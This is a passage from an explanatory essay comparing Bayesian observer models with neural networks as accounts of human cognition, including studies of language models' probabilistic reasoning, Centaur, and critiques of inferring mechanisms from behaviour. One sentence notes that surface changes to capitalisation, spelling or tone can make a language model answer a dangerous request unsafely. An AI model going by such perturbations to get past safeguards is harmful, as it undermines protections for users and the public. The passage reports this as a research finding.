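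A steady pull towards 0.5 could produce errors of this type. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3 for event A, 0.2 for event B without A, and 0.5 for at least one of the two. The first two must add up to the third. If every answer moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5, they become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, and the first two add up to 0.6. The answers for A and not-A would be 0.34 and 0.66, which still add up to 1, so testing only that rule would miss the error.

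Zhu and Griffiths also asked GPT-4 the same questions repeatedly. Like people's answers, its answers varied most for events with probabilities near 0.5 and least for events with probabilities near 0 or 1. People's answers may vary this way because they judge from a few remembered or imagined cases. With ten cases, estimates of a probability of 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.16, while estimates of 0.9 have one of 0.09. But the similarity is weak evidence of a shared process, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which leaves answers that average close to either end little room to vary.

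GPT-4 may also have picked up human errors from human writing. In another task, language models chose between gambles differently from people. After step-by-step reasoning, they almost always took the gamble with the highest expected value. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. When asked to predict people's choices, the models greatly overestimated how rational those choices would be.

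More recent models make fewer errors on simple problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each problem listed past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome. In separate questions, the model estimated the probability of an outcome for a new case and chose an action under stated costs.

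Evaluating a model's beliefs and actions separately can expose errors that cancel out. In the earlier umbrella example, the chance of rain was 0.2 and the best decision was to carry the umbrella. A model that reports a chance of 0.1 should recommend leaving it at home, which would add 0.2 to the expected loss. If it recommends carrying the umbrella anyway, its decision is right but does not follow from its stated belief.

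All three models were perfect with zero or one feature when they could reason before answering. With five features, errors appeared, mostly in the beliefs. Some of these errors may have come from a different prior rather than from bad inference. The researchers had made the outcome depend only on how many features were present, but hadn't told the models this. The errors shrank when the researchers scored the same answers under a rule based on which features were present.

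Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had more trouble choosing an action, and it made the best choice only 87 to 90 per cent of the time even when the question gave the probability. Sun and colleagues also found that training other models to report better probabilities did not necessarily improve their decisions, and that training them on decisions could improve their choices without improving the probabilities they reported. A Bayesian observer derives every decision from a posterior, so it would improve at both.

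### Choosing which evidence to collect

Most of these tests supply the evidence, but in everyday life people also choose what evidence to gather. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, studied both how players choose evidence and how they reason from it, using a game with four buttons. One button, chosen at random, lights up red 90 per cent of the time and green otherwise, while the other three light up red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with one or more buttons unavailable in some rounds, and then names the button that is usually red.

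Before the first press, each button has a 0.25 probability of being the special one. If button A turns red, its probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.375. If it turns green, its probability falls to about 0.06. The best strategy is always to press the available button with the highest posterior probability. It finds the special button in 67.8 per cent of games.

Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61 per cent of them, roughly the same as the best language model, GPT-5 Mini. The researchers split each player's shortfall into two parts by calculating how often perfect inference would have won with the player's own button presses. If perfect inference would have won 64 per cent of games for someone who won 61 per cent, poor inference would account for 3 points of the shortfall and poor choice of buttons for about 4.

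Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor inference by an average of 10.9 points, but their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0. With it, several models matched or exceeded people at inference. Every model was worse than people at choosing evidence, and the difference was statistically reliable for all but one. People also stayed closer to the best strategy than the models did when their preferred button was unavailable.

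Two players can therefore have the same overall score for different reasons. According to *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, equal performance or similar choices also do not establish that a model uses the same strategy as a person. People and models have also differed in how they choose goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people with models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a task where the learner picks its own goals.

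### Centaur

That comparison also included Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion weights, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They had rewritten each experiment as text, with the instructions, the events and the person's choices in order.

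Centaur predicted the next choice of people left out of its training data more accurately than the original Llama did, and more accurately than specialised cognitive models in almost every experiment. It also did well on tasks with a changed cover story or structure, and on some tasks from areas missing from its training. Unlike the networks that began with a distilled Bayesian prior, Centaur began with whatever Llama had learned from text, which may have included descriptions of the experiments.

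Some critics doubt that Centaur uses the instructions as a person would. One group removed them, or replaced them with an order to give a fixed answer, and reported that Centaur often still predicted what people had done under the original instructions. A model could do this by relying on people's earlier choices. For example, if people choosing between two slot machines repeat their last choice 80 per cent of the time, a model can be right 80 per cent of the time by copying that choice from the record, without using the instructions.

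This is a serious objection to treating Centaur as a model of how people understand a task. It is a weaker objection to using Centaur as a predictor, because the original tests did not use misleading instructions. Having a model play a whole session by itself is a harder test than having it predict each next choice from a person's record, because the model must continue from its own earlier choices instead of the person's.

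Other critics argue that accurate prediction is not an explanation. A network with 70 billion weights is about as hard to understand as the behaviour it predicts. In the *Nature* paper, Binz and his colleagues proposed using Centaur to improve simpler theories, which partly answers this objection. Researchers can look for choices that Centaur predicts and a simpler theory does not, then revise the theory to account for them. Binz and his colleagues did this for one decision task. Used this way, Centaur indicates how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but the explanation has to come from the simpler theory.

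### Learning from far more text than a child

Even if language models matched people perfectly in every experiment, the two would still differ in how much language they had learned from. Large models train on several trillion words, and one trillion is already 10,000 times the highest estimate of what a child hears or reads. A model's ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt is therefore not comparable with a child's.

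The button game avoids part of this problem by giving people and models the same new evidence, but it cannot equalise what they knew beforehand. Griffiths and colleagues recommend tasks that differ enough from anything in the training text and put people and machines on a roughly equal footing. They would compare errors, response times, uncertainty and the ability to explain an answer, as well as accuracy. They also point out that changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. These changes leave the content of the request the same, so a model that inferred only what the user wanted should not change its answer.

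## What each kind of model explains

Accurate prediction alone does not show what a model explains, whether the model is a Bayesian observer or a network such as Centaur. Ernst and Banks's rule correctly predicted how much people would rely on sight and on touch. The rule might explain why relying on each sense to that degree suits the task, it might reveal something about the states and operations in people's heads, or it might only be a convenient summary of what people do. Researchers also use networks for several purposes, and a network that serves one may be useless for another.

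### Three readings of a successful Bayesian model

On a functional reading, a Bayesian model explains why a behaviour suits the problem people face. The compatibility argument requires only this. The reading is most convincing when researchers have measured the environment separately from the behaviour. In *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science*, Zednik and Jäkel cite a 2003 study by Yang and Purves, who used a laser scanner to measure the distances to objects in everyday scenes. Some well-known spatial illusions made sense as adaptations to those distances, a connection nobody could have discovered by studying the eye or the brain alone.

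It is hard to show that people behave in a certain way *because* it is optimal. The philosopher David Danks pointed out in 2008 that people might act optimally through historical accident, or because they have no other options. A functional explanation therefore needs evidence that the benefits of the behaviour influenced evolution or learning. Training experiments can provide some, but those on the slow-speed prior gave conflicting results. Practice with fast motion reversed one illusion but had no consistent effect on another.

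Instrumentalism is more modest. In 2012 the philosopher Matteo Colombo and the neuroscientist Peggy Seriès described Bayesian models as "useful instruments" for predicting and summarising behaviour, without making any claim about how the mind works. The best argument for this view is that different procedures can give identical answers. In an example from Zednik and Jäkel, people sort bars into two equally common categories. Bars in category A average 10 cm and bars in category B average 12 cm, both with a standard deviation of 1 cm. One person might use Bayes' rule to work out which category is more probable, and another might answer "A" whenever a bar is shorter than 11 cm, but they would give the same answer for every bar.

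Some changes in the task might not distinguish these two people. If the experimenter blurs all the bars equally, the best cut-off is still 11 cm. But if category A becomes three times as common as B, the best cut-off for clear images rises to 11.55 cm, and only the person who uses Bayes' rule could work this out without practice.

*Beyond Single-Level Accounts* (Cooper and Peebles, 2015) describes a real case of this problem. In a 2003 study, people diagnosed virtual patients by asking about their symptoms, and learned from feedback which symptoms went with which disease. Cooper and two colleagues compared a Bayesian model, a model that adjusts associations, and a model that tests hypotheses. All three reproduced the main effects once the modellers added suitable limitations. The Bayesian model needed low starting probabilities for the symptoms and a preference for questions that might confirm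 the current guess. The associative model needed negative starting associations and some noise, and the hypothesis-testing model needed a similar preference for confirmation and a memory that faded.

Instrumentalists have more trouble explaining why a model that only summarises people's earlier answers should keep working in new conditions. When Tong and colleagues made the true percentages of coloured dots cluster around two values, the fitted prior followed the new distribution and the fitted precision kept its shape.

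Realists hold that Bayesian models describe actual mental states and operations, and the philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that the models' success supports this view. If people have one state that works as a prior and another that reflects the precision of their senses, a change in the stimuli should alter the prior but not the precision. By the same reasoning, people's failures to correctly recombine priors, noise and payoffs count against realism. So do confidence ratings that follow the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of being correct, as in the experiments by Xue and colleagues.

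Realism does not require that people do arithmetic with probabilities. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defines inference as a transition between representations that one can judge as rational or irrational, given what matters to the organism. Inference in this sense needs no conscious access, language or mental logic, so a part of the brain, and perhaps some artificial systems, could make inferences. *Literal Perceptual Inference* argues that perception literally involves inference, and that one cannot in general tell inference from association by the structure of the representations.

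These definitions make realism easier to defend, but they also reduce its conflict with neural networks. In the small transformers that Mohammadpour and Franke studied, changing one internal belief changed two predictions together, much as Bayes' rule requires. A realist who uses these definitions could accept that such a network makes inferences, even though nobody programmed it to multiply a prior by a likelihood.

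### Bayesian models as the start of a search for mechanisms

Zednik and Jäkel think the functional and instrumentalist readings describe only the first stage of a research strategy they call Bayesian reverse-engineering. In that stage, the modeller begins with an ideal observer and adjusts it until it fits people's behaviour, for example by adding sensory noise or replacing the true prior with a person's own. The modeller then looks for a procedure that could produce the same answers, and finally for a way the brain might carry it out.

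Ideas for the procedure can come from the observer's equations, from machine learning or from what psychologists know about memory. In 2010, for instance, Adam Sanborn and colleagues compared three algorithms for learning categories. One of them, a particle filter, keeps a small number of hypotheses and updates them after each example. Early examples can eliminate a hypothesis that later ones would have favoured, so the order of the examples affects what the algorithm learns. Order also affects what people learn, and Sanborn's group took this as evidence that people learn categories in a similar way.

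This strategy partly answers the critics of 2011 and 2012, who complained that modellers could fit almost anything. Two versions of an observer may fit people's choices equally well but suggest different procedures, which further experiments on behaviour or the brain can compare. The answer is only partial because a modeller can always keep the observer and attribute a failed prediction to the procedure. Zednik and Jäkel also admit that no rule determines which adjustments to make, and that successes are rare outside perception and category learning. They expect the mind to use a mixture of procedures rather than one Bayesian method for everything.

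Cooper and Peebles argue that an explanation must include the mental procedure behind behaviour from the start. If a model leaves this out, the modeller can blame memory or attention whenever it mispredicts people's choices. It is also hard to judge whether working memory is well designed without first asking why the mind has a separate working memory.

They do not recommend starting with the brain instead. By 2015, brain scans of people solving reasoning problems had linked reasoning to a complex network of regions but had not distinguished between the main psychological theories. Studies of brain damage can provide better evidence when combined with scans, because the two methods rely on different assumptions and are unlikely to agree by accident.

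### Three uses of neural networks

The most ambitious way to use a network is as a candidate mechanism, a proposal that people reach their answers by steps like the network's. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that modern networks should be taken seriously as candidates. They match people on many reasoning tasks, and studies of their internal activity suggest that they can attach values to variables, which many researchers had associated with symbol systems. But they do this in a "fuzzy" way, without the separate memory slots of a conventional computer program. Millière leaves open whether human minds work similarly.

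Researchers can also use networks to show what can be learned from given data, even if the networks don't resemble people. If a network learns grammar from text alone, the text must contain enough information for at least one kind of learner. Millière reports that language models largely agree with people about which of two similar sentences is grammatical. This challenges the view that statistical learning from strings of words cannot produce knowledge of sentence structure. It is weaker evidence about children, who hear far fewer words than the models are trained on. If a network failed to learn grammar, that would be only weak evidence that the text lacked the information, because another network might succeed. Researchers can use an ideal Bayesian learner in the same way, but only for hypotheses they have included in the model.

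Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs recommend a third use, which is to ask why a capacity has the form it has. Francl and McDermott's sound-locating networks behaved less like people after training without echoes, which supports a functional explanation of the kind Bayesian modellers offer. Danks's objection applies here too. Learning in rooms with echoes is enough to produce human-like behaviour in a network, but people might have acquired theirs in some other way.

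### The new associationism

Some lessons from neural networks may not depend on their architecture. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, considers only how networks learn. Associationism is the old theory that minds learn by gradually forming and adjusting associations in response to experience. It lost support in the 20th century, partly because critics thought this kind of learning was too weak to explain language and reasoning. Rothschild argues that recent AI has nearly destroyed that objection.

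A single method, making small adjustments to reduce error, now underlies systems with very different abilities. Language models learn by predicting missing words, and image generators learn by predicting the random noise that engineers have added to pictures. A chess program has a harder problem, because it finds out whether it has won only after a long series of moves. It can learn to predict how promising each position is by treating its own later estimates as the correct answers. Rothschild credits much of the progress to the people who found ways to give such problems a usable error signal.

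The rule that trained the single unit in the earlier bar example belongs to this family. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an almost identical rule in 1972 as a theory of how animals learn which events predict others.

Bayesians and associationists can both say that all learning follows one principle, but associationists make the stronger claim that the learning rule itself is the same everywhere. Rothschild argues that the Bayesian principle is more abstract, because each subject area needs its own hypotheses and priors, and the procedures for handling them may have little in common. A network trained by gradient descent needs no list of hypotheses and can improve after each example.

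Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild accepts that animals do not receive labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own. Brains can check a prediction against what happens next, and dopamine signals in mammals resemble the errors used to train a chess program.

Rothschild concludes that if AI systems are useful models of human learning, they support a modest associationism. This associationism allows for inborn biases about things like number and space, and for network designs far more elaborate than the early associationists imagined. It also applies only to training, since a trained language model can reason in ways that look nothing like conditioning.

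The argument is strong evidence that gradual learning from errors could produce sophisticated thought, but much weaker evidence that people learn this way. It is compatible with Bayesian observer models, because reducing squared error is one way to arrive at a posterior mean. It conflicts with the stronger Bayesian theories in which people learn by comparing explicit hypotheses.

### From similar behaviour to similar mechanisms

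Researchers who use a network as a candidate mechanism often make an argument that Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify as a logical mistake called affirming the consequent. The argument is that if a network works as people do, it will behave like them, and since it does behave like them, it works as they do. The conclusion does not follow, just as a wet pavement does not prove that it has rained.

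Guest and Martin compare a digital clock with a clockwork one. Both show the same time, but studying the digital clock's chip wouldn't teach anyone about the clockwork clock's gears. They also accuse researchers of treating successes and failures differently. When a network's answers match people's, researchers often conclude that the network works like a brain. When an invisible change to a picture of a panda makes the network classify it as a gibbon, they usually conclude only that the network needs to be modified.

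Similar behaviour can be evidence that a network and a person share a mechanism, even though it doesn't prove it, since scientists rarely have deductive proof of anything. Guest and Martin recommend looking for the best explanation of the similarity, provided there are good alternatives to compare. A match is weaker evidence if a network with a different mechanism could easily have produced it.

By Bayes' rule, passing a test is stronger evidence that a network works as people do when fewer networks that work differently would also pass. Suppose there is a 20 per cent probability that a network works as people do, and that such a network would pass a certain test 95 per cent of the time. Passing raises that probability to only 23 per cent if 80 per cent of networks that work differently would also pass, but to 83 per cent if 5 per cent of them would.

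Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that the usual tests are too easy. Researchers often rank networks by how well they predict behaviour or brain activity across a large set of images. These scores average over differences in shape, texture, size and position, so a high score does not show which features the network used. The rankings can also vary widely between datasets. One network was among the ten best at predicting activity in the primary visual cortex on one dataset and outside the top 110 on another.

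To demonstrate the problem, Bowers and several co-authors altered photographs by adding pixels that gave away the object's category, and networks learned to rely on the pixels instead of the objects. They then checked whether pairs of images that produced similar activity in such a network also did so in a visual area of macaque brains. With the pixels in suitable positions, this network matched the monkeys as closely as one trained on ordinary photographs.

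Bowers and his co-authors recommend controlled experiments instead. For example, an experimenter can create an image with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant's skin. People call it a cat, while many networks rely more on the texture. A network's result is informative because the image separates two features that normally occur together.

The article appeared with replies from other researchers, several of whom accepted the failures but drew different conclusions:

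- Tal Golan and 14 colleagues argued that networks are a language for stating hypotheses, not a single hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The discovery that networks relied on texture, for example, led to training methods that reduced the problem.
- Christopher Summerfield and Jessica Thompson blamed the training task. Labelling pictures of single objects rewards shortcuts, whereas animals need vision to understand scenes and act in them.
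- Michael Tarr thought that few scientists literally believed that networks were models of the human visual system. He valued them as stand-ins that help researchers study the effects of particular assumptions.
- Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that can cover many psychological phenomena at once.

Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, agreed with much of the criticism. They found that networks' strategies diverged further from people's as the networks became larger and more accurate. But they proposed improving the training rather than abandoning the networks.

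Golan's reply resembles the defence of Bayesian models that Griffiths's group made in 2012, when Jeffrey Bowers was also among the critics. The reply is a fair defence of neural networks as a framework, but if networks can express any mechanism, the success of one network is not evidence for networks in general, and each proposed mechanism has to pass its own tests.

In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) suggest that harder and more varied tasks would make those tests more informative, because fewer mechanisms can handle all of them. In experiments where people learn about only two or three objects at a time, a standard model of learning from rewards may be indistinguishable from simple associations combined with working memory. With more objects, the models' predictions differ. Similarly, the clocks show the same time today, but leaving them untouched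 for a month would distinguish them, because the clockwork one will stop.

### The same mistake in arguments for Bayesian processing

The same argument applies to Bayesian models as to networks. In 2006, Wei Ji Ma and three colleagues wrote that people's near-optimal performance in many tasks implies that "neurons both represent probability distributions and combine those distributions" roughly according to Bayes' rule. Zednik and Jäkel call this inference untenable, because many procedures can produce the same near-optimal answers. Ma's 2022 textbook more cautiously states that Bayesian models are not mechanistic models.

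A complaint similar to Guest and Martin's about unequal treatment can be made about Bayesian models. A realist may take an observer model's good fit as evidence of Bayesian processing, but if the fit is poor, the modeller can try a different prior or cost function.

People's shift between sight and touch is weak evidence for Bayesian processing, because the alternative mechanism that Ernst and Banks described would produce it too. As with networks, correct responses to new combinations of prior, noise and payoff would be better evidence. Recordings from the brain would not necessarily settle the question, because a posterior could be decoded even from Kalburge and Lengyel's copying network, which had calculated nothing.

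### What would happen if something changed?

We can compare the frameworks by what each can predict about a change, without assuming anything about mechanisms. The examples all come from models and experiments described earlier.

| What changes | Bayesian observer model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Doubling the spread of the stimuli should raise a weight of 0.8 to 0.94, once people have learned the new range | MotionNet's illusion reversed after training in which slow sequences had higher contrast |
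| Noise | Ernst and Banks predicted the new weights from measurements of each sense | Orhan and Ma's networks adjusted because their inputs indicated reliability, but a fitted line cannot |
| Payoff | The same posterior gives a new best response, which people came close to in a timing task | A network that outputs only an average usually needs new training |
| Training history | No prediction if the model takes the prior as given | A network trained on many more dogs than goats called a goat a dog |
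| Damaged part | No prediction without a mechanism | Disrupting the weights made Kharratzadeh and Shultz's system neglect base rates |

Bayesian models do best when a change in the task affects a quantity in their equations. They can then make a prediction without any new fitting, and experimenters can test it on people. A more elaborate Bayesian model can also learn its prior from experience. But if the order of the examples carries no information, an ideal learner will end with the same beliefs whatever the order, while the final beliefs of people and networks may depend on it.

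Networks are most useful for explaining the effects of training and damage, which observer models usually leave out. However, the results apply to people only if people learn or respond to damage in similar ways. For instance, no experiment on people could check MotionNet's reversal.

Good predictions under ordinary conditions do not guarantee good answers to these questions, as the critics' tests of Centaur with altered instructions suggest.

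In Zednik and Jäkel's view, a description that correctly predicts what would happen in other circumstances does not explain a behaviour unless it also reveals something about the mechanism. By this standard, no observer model explains anything by itself. That seems too strict for the shift from sight to touch. Noise in the image causes the shift, and an experimenter can vary the noise and watch people change how much they rely on each sense, without knowing how their neurons combine the two. The standard is more reasonable for the effects of brain damage, which nobody can predict without knowing what the damaged part does.
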